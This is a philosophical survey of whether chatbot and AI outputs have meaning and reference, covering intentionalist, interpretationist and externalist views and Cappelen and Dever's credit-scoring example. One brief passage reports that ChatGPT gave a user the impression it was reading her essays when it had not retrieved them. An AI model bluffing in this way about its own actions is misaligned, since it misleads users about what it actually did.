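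Pretending that a chatbot's outputs have meaning is often useful. A user who asks whether any mammals can fly, and gets an output about bats, will take "bat" to mean the animal, because the sporting sense would make the output irrelevant and obviously false. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, she could not misunderstand the output, because there is no correct reading. She should choose the reading that is likely to add most to her knowledge. They acknowledge that if an output is not testimony, it is unclear what justifies a person in relying on it.

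The usefulness of chatbots does not refute this account, since people also learn from tree rings, which have no linguistic meaning. But its defenders need to explain why English conventions in particular are so useful for interpreting the outputs. A reader who applies them to a chatbot's answers about capital cities will form many true beliefs, while no pretence about ant trails would make them informative. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can point out that the people who wrote the training text used these words with their English meanings, often to state facts, and that training preserved many of the resulting patterns. An externalist will cite the same history as the reason the outputs have their English meanings. Both sides can therefore explain why the outputs are useful.

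"Pretence" is also an odd description of what users do. Ezra Klein was not pretending when he took GPT-5's output to name real camps, and he would probably not agree that it meant nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that such users misunderstand how the text came about, but then many users are mistaken rather than pretending.

### Slips of the tongue and moves in chess

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three propositions that cannot all be true:

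- Chatbot outputs are meaningful.
- Chatbot outputs are meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the claim that outputs are meaningful, whereas Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaning requires intentions, which they argue is false even for people. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue she says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She loses the point, even if everybody realises that it was a slip. Her sentence is false, although she did not intend to use the word "rats" or to express anything about rats.

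Dr. X's instruction to the nurse, which led to the wrong patient receiving medicine at the wrong time, also had a content he never had in mind. In another version, he accidentally sends the nurse a text message written for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." A nurse who carries out a test at four is wrong about what the doctor meant. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to add that the nurse was under the illusion that the words had a meaning.

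These cases count against any theory on which a speaker must intend to express a proposition in order to express it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye state a requirement close to this, but they could adopt a weaker one. The contestant intends to speak English and has implicit beliefs about what "rats" means, and Dr. X intends to communicate with somebody. In each example the speaker lacks one intention but has others, so none of the examples shows that a producer with no intentions at all could mean something. Similarly, a chess player whose hand slips and puts his rook on the wrong square may still have made a move, but a cat that pushes the rook there has not, because it is not playing.

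Stone and Stojnić compare chatbots to chess programs. A chess program does not intend to follow the rules, yet people rightly interpret its outputs as moves because its programmers made it carry out the right calculations. On Lewis's theory, taking part in a convention requires intentional coordination. They hold that a chatbot's outputs can be meaningful even if it does not take part in the conventions of English, as long as its design makes it conform to them.

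The chess program is a better case than the slips because the program itself has no intentions. But its programmers built it to play by those rules, whereas Stone and Stojnić themselves stress that engineers do not design the form and content of a chatbot's outputs in any transparent way. Chess moves also have no content. The rules determine how a move changes the position on the board, but a sentence about Madrid has to concern a city outside the language. The analogy therefore supports the claim that chatbots produce English sentences more than the claim that those sentences are about Spain.

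Someone who talks in her sleep may be a closer comparison. If she says "The trains are late", she probably doesn't intend to tell anybody anything, and she asserts nothing. Yet her words still seem to be English and to be about trains. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could suppose that a thought in her dream caused the words, which might be enough for an implicit intention. Or they could say that the words keep the meaning they had when she used them awake. But if past intentions can give meaning to words that nobody now intends, it is unclear why those intentions must be the producer's own and couldn't be those of the people who wrote a model's training text.

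### Crediting models with intentions

One could also accept that meaning requires intentions and argue that chatbots have them. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended versions of this view, and Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider how it applies to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They judge an explanation by whether its predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. A person's desire for coffee explains why she buys a cup, and we can also use it to predict that she will not want more after drinking a lot. A desire to reach the ground does not explain why an apple falls, because nothing besides its falling indicates when the apple has this desire.

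Interpretationism does not imply that every fluent program has a mind. An interpretationist will say that ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple pattern-matching, had no beliefs, even though it might convince somebody for an hour that it did. A description of its mechanism predicts its replies, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it does.

A complete description of a large language model's mechanism is far too complicated to use for predicting its outputs. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asking it to list features of Lu. It might output that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. We can easily predict this if we suppose that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history. The hypothesis can also help when the model invents details. If the model outputs, without any evidence, that Lu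 teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the hypothesis would fail, and a model that was equally inconsistent about everything would have no beliefs. Occasional failures don't rule out beliefs, because people also have speech errors and false memories that their beliefs do not explain.

Interpretationism does not require any particular inner mechanism, so an interpretationist can set aside most of the evidence from tokens and training. Randomness still matters because it can make a model's answers inconsistent. It would count more against attributing a belief about the source of an obscure quotation than against attributing one about Madrid. However, Hattiangadi and Schoubye understand attitudes in terms of inner representations, and Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge that philosophers have no generally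 accepted theory of what attitudes are.

Having a belief about Lu also does not entail intending to communicate something about Lu. To attribute that intention, an interpretationist needs behaviour that the intention would explain, such as rewording an answer after a user has misunderstood it. Chatbots do this, but a learned preference for text that raters liked might explain it too. The interpretationist has to show that attributing the intention gives better predictions, or equally good ones with less work.

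In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the much bolder "Whole Hog Thesis" that sophisticated language models such as ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents, with understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. They think it is a fallacy to infer from low-level computational details that a model is "just" a certain kind of mechanism. As Stone and Stojnić describe the position, people make sense of chatbots by attributing a rich set of attitudes to them, and these attributions are so reliable that philosophers should be very cautious about mistrusting them.

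Critics often name something that models supposedly lack, such as a body or a connection between their words and the world. Cappelen and Dever reply either that models have it or that cognition does not require it, often citing the diversity of human capacities. They call their approach evidential rather than functionalist and deliberately leave out consciousness.

This position reverses the argument for meaninglessness. If outputs are obviously meaningful, and meaning requires intentions, then models have intentions. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where Grice's followers went wrong. Users can also be badly mistaken in what they attribute to a model. Amanda Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT would lead many people to think that it was reading her essays when it had not retrieved them. But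 the example doesn't refute the thesis that models have intentions, because a person who bluffs about what he has read still has intentions.

Cappelen and Dever hold that artificial systems can refer to things without having intentions, so they do not need the thesis to show that outputs have content. The thesis may even make the content of outputs less certain, because they speculate that models could have "alien" contents beyond human conceptual schemes. If the Madrid string had such content, its meaning might be determinate but different from what English speakers take it to be.

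## Borrowing reference from a linguistic community

Even if chatbots have no intentions, their words might refer to things because of the people those words came from. Externalists hold that people who know almost nothing about Cicero can still talk about him because they borrow a reference that earlier speakers established. A model that has learned "Madrid" from many texts about the city might borrow the name's reference in the same way, unless borrowing requires an intention.

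### Chains and the division of labour

In Kripke's account, a name starts with what he calls a baptism, in which somebody gives a thing the name by pointing to it or describing it. The people present then use the name in front of others, who pick it up and pass it on. A later speaker in this chain refers to the thing originally named, even if most of what she believes about it is false. Mandelkern and Linzen call this picture an idealisation, because the origins of many words are diffuse and complicated. They also note that a name can refer to someone who never went by it. Suppose Peano's and Gödel's contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel", and only later generations named them "Peano" and "Gödel". Anyone who now uses "Peano" would still be referring to Peano.

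Putnam described a related phenomenon for general words, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Anyone who cares about gold needs the word "gold", but only a few people need to be able to tell gold from other metals. The community as a whole has that ability, and its members can rely on one another. This is why a person who cannot tell an elm from a beech still says something false if she points to an elm and calls it a beech.

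Burge extended the point to thoughts. He imagined a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only the joints. Now suppose the patient's body and experiences had been exactly the same, but doctors and dictionaries applied "arthritis" to a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. He would then have had a different belief. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch give a parallel example with a name in *Reference Without Deference* (2024). Max knows only that Alfred is a doorman at a bar in Hoboken. If Alfred's identical twin, Albert, had been given that name and job instead, everything might have seemed the same to Max, but he would have been talking about Albert.

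### The argument from "Peano"

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models by filling in the story of Luke, the student who sent a text message about Peano. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of a single false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, because his message is a false claim about Peano and not a true one about Gödel.
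2. Luke has no experience of Peano and cannot tell him apart from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. So his experience, abilities and beliefs don't explain why his word refers to Peano.
3. The history of the word explains it, since Luke's use leads back through the article and other people's uses to Peano himself.
4. A model that learns from the same article receives a word with the same history.
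5. If the model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, its "Peano" refers to Peano too.

The fourth step is the reply to the objection that models receive only the form of words. A word's history can matter even if its user is mistaken about it, as Luke is when he believes that his use of "Peano" traces back to the discoverer of incompleteness.

Mandelkern and Linzen find it tricky to say whether a model satisfies the condition in the fifth step. They offer only some initial evidence that one does, namely that chatbots use language and respond to people in apparently ordinary ways. On an externalist view this evidence is rather weak, because a randomly assembled program might, by an enormous fluke, produce the same replies even though its word "Peano" would have no connection with Peano.

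They also consider whether a speaker must be disposed to draw certain inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". If so, models can easily meet this requirement, because they learn how words relate to each other, and the supposed difficulty was about how words relate to the world.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation from the world need not prevent reference. They imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the outside is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He learns to use it competently and sends messages such as "Get me out of here!" If he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, most people would probably accept that he is referring to Peano. However, Izzy is a human who wants to get out, and presumably he intends to communicate. His case supports the claim that a speaker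 can refer to things without ever having perceived them, but it leaves open whether something that has no intentions could do so.

### Water and oxygen

Gary Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* (2025) objects to the third step. Ostertag uses the name "naïve externalism" for the view that a word's history fixes its reference without help from anyone's beliefs or intentions. His objection relies on contrastivism, a theory of explanation on which "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?" and a good answer must cite a difference between the two. For example, the disease paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. Untreated syphilis can still explain why John developed paresis and José and Maryan did not, as long as neither of them had untreated syphilis.

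The history of "water" passes this test when the alternative is XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth, because H₂O, unlike XYZ, has played a part in that history. But Ostertag asks why "water" refers to H₂O rather than to oxygen. Every molecule of H₂O contains oxygen, so any causal chain from the word back to H₂O also leads back to oxygen. Adding a baptism doesn't help, because oxygen was present at that too.

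Even if most people defer to chemists about "water", chemists do not use the word only in the presence of pure H₂O. At dinner they ask for a glass of water and don't mind what else is in it. If the rest of us defer only to what they say at work, a naïve externalist must explain how we pick out the right occasions. Even at work, their usage varies. Ostertag cites the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who points out that a chemist asking for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, while one doing an isotopically sensitive experiment may need something more specific.

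A defender of naïve externalism could reject contrastivism and say that an explanation need not address every alternative. Ostertag seems right to answer that once everyone knows the history of "water" also involves oxygen, citing that history no longer explains why the word refers to H₂O. Names also show that causal contact alone does not select a referent, since anyone present at Peano's baptism was also in the presence of his nose.

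This is a serious objection to a general theory of how words get their reference, but a model that borrows a reference doesn't have to establish one. The people who wrote the training text already had whatever makes "water" refer to H₂O rather than oxygen, whether that is their interests, their dispositions or something else. The difference Ostertag asks for is that the model got the word from people who were using it to refer to H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen can give this answer because they appeal to histories of "referential use", and not only to contact with a substance. They would have to give up the claim that history without anybody's beliefs or abilities accounts for reference in general, but their conclusion about models needs only the weaker claim that reference, once established, can pass from people to a model.

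Ostertag's further objection does apply to this weaker claim. In Kripke's account, an intention to preserve reference links one speaker to the next, and a naïve externalist leaves this intention out. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents outputs from referring if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require deference, but he has doubts about both.

### The intention to defer

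Kripke held that a speaker must intend to preserve a name's reference when learning it, and his example of an aardvark called Napoleon shows why. The owner learned the name from people who used it for the emperor, so the causal connection is intact, but she is not referring to the emperor when she calls her aardvark "Napoleon".

The example refutes a principle that Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "Weak Deference" and attribute to Mandelkern and Linzen. On this principle, a use of a word has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the word by interacting with a community that has a history of using it with that meaning. The aardvark's owner meets this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen's published argument is more cautious because it requires the right kind of chain, but they do not explain what makes a chain the right kind.

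Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish several intentions that borrowing might require. Luke's case shows that he need not intend "Peano" to refer to whoever fits his beliefs, since that would be Gödel. More plausibly, he must intend the word to refer to whatever its history in his community determines. But if this meant consciously thinking about speech communities, small children could not refer to anything. A "lightweight" version requires only that a speaker implicitly represent herself as part of a community and intend to conform to its use of the word. Ants do not meet this condition, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do. They mention that people readily say a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and that models may learn to represent writers' communicative intentions in order to predict their words. Neither point gives much support to the view that models meet the condition.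 People may be speaking figuratively about the robotic arm, and Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy object in *On the referential capacity of language models* (2024) that representing somebody else's intentions is different from forming one's own.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a speaker's general intention to go along with her community may settle which language she is speaking, but that she often also needs a specific intention about what a word refers to. They illustrate this intention with their own version of the example, in which Lucy reads about Peano on an unreliable website. She has no beliefs about the site's author and performs no special act of deferring. She defers in that she acquired a concept, PEANO, from the page, and this concept now guides her use of the name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", a second concept, PEANO*, would be needed to explain that use. They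 argue that models have no such concepts and so cannot defer even implicitly.

On this account, however, deferring depends largely on where a concept came from and what it causes. A network might have something similar. If its training text included both histories of mathematics and a blog about an aardvark called Peano, it could develop two stable patterns of activation for the name, as Stone and Stojnić suppose it does for the two words spelled "racket". Each pattern would have its own source in the text and its own effects on the output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that these patterns were concepts, because they think vectors carry no information about what words mean. Their reply depends mostly on that premise, which the evidence from tokens and training does not establish.

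Cappelen and Deutsch defend a more radical view, pure externalism, which does without deference. Much of their criticism concerns the idea, which philosophers often attribute to Putnam and Burge, that ordinary speakers refer to arthritis or gold by deferring to experts. Cappelen and Deutsch point out that neither Putnam's nor Burge's famous paper mentions deference. Putnam's point was that people rely on experts to find out whether something is gold. This is an ordinary way of learning about the world, and it differs from wanting one's word to refer to whatever the experts refer to.

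It is also hard to say who the experts would be. A leading specialist on arthritis may speak only Mandarin and never have used the English word, and a linguist who is an expert on the word may know nothing about the disease. Defining the experts as specialists who use "arthritis" correctly would be circular, because their use is supposed to determine which uses are correct. And someone who thinks a religious guru is the authority on arthritis still refers to arthritis when he uses the word.

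Cappelen and Deutsch hold that similar cases count against Kripke's requirement of an intention to preserve reference. But the guru's follower could easily meet that requirement, since he may intend to use "arthritis" as the people around him do even though he is wrong about whom to trust. A better counterexample would be a speaker who refers without any such intention. A toddler who says "Madrid" because her brother just said it might be one, unless repeating the name already counts as having a lightweight intention.

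A pure externalist must also explain why the aardvark's owner doesn't refer to the emperor. The natural explanation is that she performed a new baptism and her later uses belong to the chain it started, not that she lacked an intention to defer. If this is right, a speaker who picks up a name without starting a new chain continues the old one by default. This account explains the example at least as well as Kripke's, and it would allow a model to borrow a reference without intending to.

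### Design and grammar instead of intention

Steffen Koch develops a similar idea in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025). He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and argues that many of their words still refer to the same things as ours. His argument covers proper names and "paradigm terms", a much wider class that includes words for kinds of things, such as "water".

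In a later reply to a critic, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch separates learning a name from using it. A speaker must intend to preserve the name's reference when she learns it, but afterwards she only has to avoid forming a conflicting intention. A model without intentions can't form a conflicting one, so it needs a substitute only for the intention at the learning stage. Koch finds this substitute in the model's design, since engineers build models to keep using words as they are used in the training text. Kripke's account requires an intention because people are free to use a name for something else, and Koch argues that a model has no such freedom.

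Models do use existing names for new things. If a user asks for a bedtime story about a hamster, a chatbot might output "Napoleon hid his seeds under the wheel", and this "Napoleon" is not the emperor. Koch could answer that the model is still following human practice, since authors often give famous names to invented animals. But then being designed to follow human practice isn't enough to determine whether a particular "Napoleon" belongs to the emperor's chain. Something else must determine that, such as the surrounding text or the learned pattern that produced the name.

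In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), Mitchell Green disputes Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as people. Green argues that models represent words as vectors that depend on statistics, and that they cannot see a red beach ball, let alone describe it as a person would. Koch replies that his claim was about what engineers build models to do, not how the models do it. The causal theory does not require speakers to be able to perceive what they refer to, and someone who could not apologise or issue warnings could still use names.

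Green thinks J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act offers an easier route. A speaker performs a phatic act by uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, and need not know what they mean. If Green said "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun followed by a verb, his "Mbwa" would still refer to dogs. Dust that settled into the same letters would contain no words, because grammar had no influence on where it fell. Models have learned a great deal of grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their standard meaning. His argument would cover every kind of word, not only names and paradigm terms.

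Koch answers that phatic acts do require intentions. Austin wrote that a speaker must utter words "as belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that the speaker must intend them to belong to it. If someone's cough sounds exactly like "go", she has not said "go", even if her grammar is good. But Koch himself lets design replace the intention that Kripke required, so Green could likewise say that a model utters English words as English because engineers built it to produce English.

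Koch's other objection is more damaging. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random, and by coincidence somebody has that name. Even if he uses it in grammatical English, he clearly hasn't referred to that person. Grammar can show that a string functions as a name without connecting it to anyone in particular. Green could deny that Koch has produced that person's name, perhaps because Koch didn't learn it from anybody who used it. But then reference would depend on causal history again, which the appeal to grammar was supposed to make unnecessary.

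*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, another reply to Koch, denies that a model's uses of names are connected to human chains of communication. It still holds that outputs can have meaning and be true or false, and appeals to design and derivative reference to explain how.

### Do words refer at all?

Baggio and Murphy criticise the argument about "Peano" from the standpoint of internalism, the view that meaning depends on what goes on inside speakers' minds. They initially grant the argument for names and words for natural kinds, but point out that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss no other words. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" also have histories of use, but these don't lead back to any object that somebody could have baptised. Baggio and Murphy think they lead back to concepts. If borrowing works only for names, a chatbot could borrow the reference of "Madrid" and "Spain" but might have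 no meaning for "is the capital of", in which case the Madrid string as a whole would lack content.

An externalist can reply that borrowing need not depend on how the original speakers came to mean something. Burge's patient shares a concept of arthritis with his doctors although he understands it badly. If the people who wrote the training text meant something by "capital", a critic would need a further argument to show that a model could borrow their names but not this word.

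Baggio and Murphy also deny that model tokens have the right kind of history. The program that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", which nobody uses as a word. But a word can have a history that its parts lack. Luke typed his message one letter at a time, and the letter "P" does not refer to anybody.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people refer by using words, as P. F. Strawson argued in 1950, but the words themselves do not refer. The word "lion" does not pick out any lion on its own, though a speaker can use "that lion" to refer to one. Luke's message and the ants' trail consist of exactly the same marks, and Baggio and Murphy attribute the difference between them to the reader, who suspects that Luke was trying to communicate. They also doubt that ordinary sentences match events in the world in the way externalists suppose. If John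 and James are hunting each other, one can say that John chased James athletically but not skilfully, and that James chased John skilfully but unathletically. Baggio and Murphy assume that both sentences describe the same event, which could not be both skilful and unskilful. An externalist could reply that there were two chases, one by each man.

If no words refer, chatbots are not unusual in producing words that don't. Baggio and Murphy still see a difference, because people can refer to things and models lack the mental structures this requires. But they also want to count it as false when a chatbot writes, in a biography of Peano, that he taught in Bologna. They therefore suggest that an output can be *about* electrons or Peano even if nothing in it refers to them. The output would have the same subject matter as the same claim made by a person.

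As it stands, this test is too easy to pass, since the ants' trail would also have been about Peano if a person had written it. Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model that learned only from photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences. They consider it obvious that nothing philosophically interesting would follow, however fluent and accurate the model was. An externalist can agree and explain that this model differs from one trained on Wikipedia because Wikipedia's writers were using "Peano" to refer to Peano, while the ants were not using the name at all.

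### Joining a community

In an earlier draft of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen mainly asked whether a model belongs to the linguistic community whose use of the name "Peano" leads back to Peano. Luke, in their example, joined that community by reading a line about Peano. In the published version, they ask instead whether a model's use of the name is connected to Peano by the right kind of chain. They also allow that a model's words might refer even if the model is not a member of the community, as Lederman and Mahowald hold.

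The change is an improvement, because it is unclear what membership in a linguistic community involves. If anybody who uses words learned from a community belongs to it, a trained model is a member, but calling it one adds nothing to the claim that its words have a certain history. If members must also be able to correct one another, ask what somebody meant and introduce names that others adopt, training on a community's text is not enough. During pre-training, nobody talks to the model, and it only predicts what people have already written. Baggio and Murphy say that models would at best be highly atypical members, since they cannot locate themselves in social or physical space. They suggest that the characters a model plays in conversation are better candidates, and compare these characters to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* games whose voice comes from recordings of somebody long dead.

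Borrowing does not seem to require membership in the more demanding sense. Suppose an archaeologist deciphers a clay tablet and learns the name of an otherwise unknown merchant. Everyone who used the name died thousands of years ago, so none of them can correct her or accept her into their community. She can still use the name to refer to the merchant, even if she gets most of the facts about him wrong. She also intends to refer to him, so the example does not show that a model could do the same without an intention. But it does suggest that a model's failure to take part in a community's conversations does not by itself prevent it from borrowing reference.

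A chatbot does take part in conversations once people use it. Mandelkern and Linzen report that the philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts an externalist argument for reference in chatbots but rejects it for language models as such. Conversation can supply a name that training did not. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks what to feed him, it may output "Napoleon needs plenty of insects." If this "Napoleon" refers to anything, it refers to the aardvark, and its chain leads back to a baptism that may have happened after training ended.

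## Cappelen and Dever's externalism for machines

A chatbot may be able to borrow the reference of "Madrid" because it learned the name from text by people who were already using it. Many AI systems were not trained on such text. A bank's scoring program, for example, may output only a number, which the bank treats as information about a particular applicant. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) ask what could give such an output its content. They wrote the book before they defended the Whole Hog Thesis, and its argument does not require machines to have beliefs or intentions.

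### Lucie's credit score

Cappelen and Dever's main example is Lucie, who applies for a mortgage on her bank's website. She supplies her financial history and access to her social media accounts, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a low credit score of 550. The bank turns her down without any employee looking at her case. The bank can tell Lucie that "550" measures how creditworthy she is, but Cappelen and Dever are more interested in what makes it mean that. A complete record of the network's calculations would explain why it produced 550 rather than 720, but not why either number is about creditworthiness, or about Lucie.

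Alfred, a sceptic in a dialogue early in the book, thinks there is nothing to explain. In his view SmartCredit only computes. The network takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them, and outputs another number, which the bank finds useful. But this doesn't explain why a bank would use 550 to decide about a mortgage, and about Lucie's in particular. If the number has nothing to do with her or with lending, it is hard to see how it could be a reason to turn her down.

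A more careful sceptic could say that Lucie's score is merely evidence. People with low scores have often defaulted, so the bank can learn something from her score, just as a doctor can learn from a rash that a child has measles. The score would then have only what Grice called natural meaning. Cappelen and Dever return to this view near the end of the book, and it is harder to dismiss than Alfred's. Its main difficulty is accounting for error. If Lucie would have repaid every instalment, most people would call her score wrong, whereas a rash with an unusual cause is misleading but not false. The sceptic can reply that scores are also only ever misleading.

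In a review also called *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant says the book's "essential premise" is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as human utterances. The book mainly explains how they could have those contents, and it is unlikely to persuade someone who already thinks the appearance is an illusion.

### Removing what is merely human

Externalism suits this problem because a machine has a history and surroundings even if it has no mind. However, externalists built their theories around human speakers. Kripke's theory, for example, requires speakers who intend to keep a name's reference, so taken literally it excludes SmartCredit from the start. Cappelen and Dever therefore adapt such theories, roughly as follows:

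1. Take an externalist theory that works well for people.
2. Find the conditions in it that reflect how people happen to do things.
3. Replace them with more general conditions that people meet in one way and machines might meet in another.
4. Apply the general theory to the machine and see what content it assigns.

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, suggest how one might adapt a theory like Donald Davidson's to machines. On such a theory, the right interpretation of a speaker is the one that makes the best rational sense of how she gets from perception to action. If a machine neither perceives nor acts, one could replace perception with data input and action with data output. Cappelen and Dever also ask whether programmers' intentions could play the role that a speaker's intentions play in Grice's theory.

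Cappelen and Dever look for a "sweet spot" in how far to abstract from the human case. Too little abstraction excludes machines merely for being unlike people. But if the only remaining requirement is that something caused the output, then a footprint has content as well.

### The predicate "high risk"

Suppose SmartCredit also labels some applicants "high risk". Here the book starts from Kripke's theory of names, in which a baptism anchors a name to its bearer and later uses preserve the link. Kripke thought words for kinds work similarly. People anchor "gold" to samples of the metal, and the word then applies to anything of the same kind.

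Nobody inside SmartCredit points to a sample, but training can serve a similar purpose. Engineers might give the network the records of 100,000 past borrowers, with the defaulters marked. The training algorithm compares the network's labels with these marks and adjusts the network until it mostly attaches "high risk" to defaulters. As in the human case, the examples set a standard for later uses. The engineers then fix the network's internal values and the bank runs it on new applicants, which preserves the link without the network intending to do so.

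The theory also explains how the label can be wrong. Even if the network relies heavily on postcodes, "high risk" need not mean "lives in one of these postcodes", just as "gold" need not mean "yellow metal" to someone who recognises gold by its colour. If Lucie lives in such a postcode but is a safe borrower, the label is false of her.

However, the examples do not fully determine what the label means. The defaulters in the records were bad risks, but they were also customers of this bank who borrowed under particular economic conditions. Ostertag's problem about water and oxygen arises again. It gets worse if the marks record loan officers' opinions rather than actual defaults, because the label might then mean only that such officers would distrust the applicant.

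Alternatively, the engineers may have taken the phrase "high risk" from bankers and passed it on to the program. The label would then keep the bankers' meaning, even if the network learned from its training records to pick out a slightly different group. Cappelen and Dever offer a schema that leaves such choices open. Mahant similarly describes the book as making "high-level, framework observations" about how a theory of AI content should proceed.

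### Names and mental files

Kripke's chains suit SmartCredit's names less well, since the network may identify applicants only by number and never receive the name "Lucie". For names, the book uses the theory of mental files. A mental file is a store in which a thinker keeps information she takes to be about one thing. When she meets a new colleague, she opens a file and adds his name, his job and whatever else she learns. Gareth Evans argued in 1973 that a name refers to the dominant source of the information speakers associate with it, which is roughly the thing that most of the information came from, even if much of that information is false.

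Cappelen and Dever take up an example from Evans in which a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Fifty years later a hermit settles nearby. A few old villagers mistake him for the man who left and call him Turnip, and younger people pick up the name. The old villagers' information comes mainly from the man who left, so they still refer to him and are wrong about where he is. After they die, everybody's information comes from the hermit, and "Turnip" refers to him. The reference has changed although nobody held a new baptism or decided to rename anyone.

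People gather such information by perceiving things and talking to each other, while a network receives data. If we set that difference aside, the principle is that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. The principle must also cover data that arrives after training, since Lucie was probably not among the borrowers in the training records. Suppose her application contains forty items of data, and a clerk has mistakenly included three about a man called Luc. The score is still about Lucie, though it may be inaccurate. If thirty-eight came from Luc, the principle implies that the score is about him. But the bank would more likely call it a wrong score for Lucie, because her name is on the application and the decision will affect her.

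The principle cannot assign a referent until something else determines how many files the model has and which one is in use. Michael Jordan, for example, is the name of both a basketball player and a machine-learning researcher who taught at Berkeley. Suppose a model's training text uses the name in 9,700 passages about the player and 300 about the researcher. If the model keeps everything in one file, the player is the dominant source, and the output "Michael Jordan taught at Berkeley" is a false claim about him. If it keeps two files, and the one with the 300 passages produced the output, the same string is a true claim about the researcher.

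Counting passages is also too crude a measure of dominance. Evans thought dominance depended on the amount of information, how much of a person's life it covered, and why speakers were interested in that person. A network may have nothing that corresponds to such an interest, so an externalist account of machines would have to replace this human feature too.

Names such as "Muhammad" are harder still because millions of people have them. Perhaps no single Muhammad is the dominant source of everything a model has received under that name, in which case the name would refer to nobody. Or perhaps the dominant source is the Prophet. Then if a user asks for help with a letter about her tenant Muhammad, and the chatbot outputs "Muhammad's lease ends in June", the output would be about the Prophet. Neither result is acceptable. But the objection assumes that a model has one file for each spelling.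 If the conversation opens a new file, the tenant is its dominant source because the user typed the information about him. A defender of the principle can therefore answer the objection, but only with an account of what a file is in a network. People sort information into files by treating some of it as about the same person. For a model, the natural counterpart is a learned pattern that keeps the facts about one Muhammad together and separate from those about another.

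The principle may also confuse representing something with being caused by it. The sun is the dominant cause of a sunburn, but a sunburn doesn't denote the sun, and most effects don't represent their causes. Cappelen and Dever can answer that the principle applies only to sources of information in a file, and that a sunburn is not a file. This reply is fair, but it depends heavily on what counts as a file. A paper folder is about Lucie because clerks put her documents in it and consult them when they deal with her. Her beliefs about herself don't depend on clerks to be about her. Unlike the folder, a network sorts and combines information by itself, but people use the results. Whether its states count as files depends on which of these facts matters.

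### From a label to a claim

Even if SmartCredit can denote Lucie and has a label that means high risk, these two parts alone do not make a claim. A list that contains "Lucie" and "high risk" is neither true nor false. A claim also requires what philosophers call predication, which is applying the property to the person.

The book starts from an act-theoretic view of predication, like those of Peter Hanks and Scott Soames. On this view, a thinker predicates high risk of Lucie by performing a mental act of applying that property to her. If SmartCredit performs no mental acts, a more general account of predication is needed. Cappelen and Dever propose a teleofunctional account, which explains predication by what a state or output is for. SmartCredit's output would predicate high risk of Lucie because its function is to sort her with the high-risk applicants, so that the bank can treat her accordingly.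 That function could come from the designers' purposes or from training, which keeps the internal values that sort applicants well.

The book uses Kripke's theory for the predicate, Evans's for names and a functional theory for predication. There is some justification for combining them, since names, predicates and predication differ from one another in human language too. In their later paper, Cappelen and Dever say that different kinds of expression may get their contents in different ways. But if a theorist can choose a separate theory for each part of the output, and then adjust it, a critic will suspect that she chose the theories to give SmartCredit the content its owners expect.

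### What makes a theory of content the right one

To answer that suspicion, they need to explain why one theory rather than another is correct for a given system, a subject they call meta-metasemantics. A metasemantic theory such as Kripke's uses the causal chain behind the name to explain what "Aristotle" refers to. Meta-metasemantics explains why that chain, rather than the descriptions the speaker associates with the name, determines the reference. One possible explanation in the 2024 paper is that people use names to pass on information about distant things that they track imperfectly. Names can do this better if their reference survives people's mistakes.

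In the book, Cappelen and Dever use Timothy Williamson's idea that the right interpretation of a person maximises what she knows, not how many of her beliefs are true. Williamson imagined a man who believes he can read a stranger's life in her face. The detailed beliefs he forms by looking at one woman are false of her but, by coincidence, all true of another woman he has never met. If the right interpretation maximised true beliefs, his beliefs would be about the absent woman. But he can't know anything about the absent woman by looking at somebody else, so maximising knowledge favours interpreting his beliefs as being about the woman he sees.

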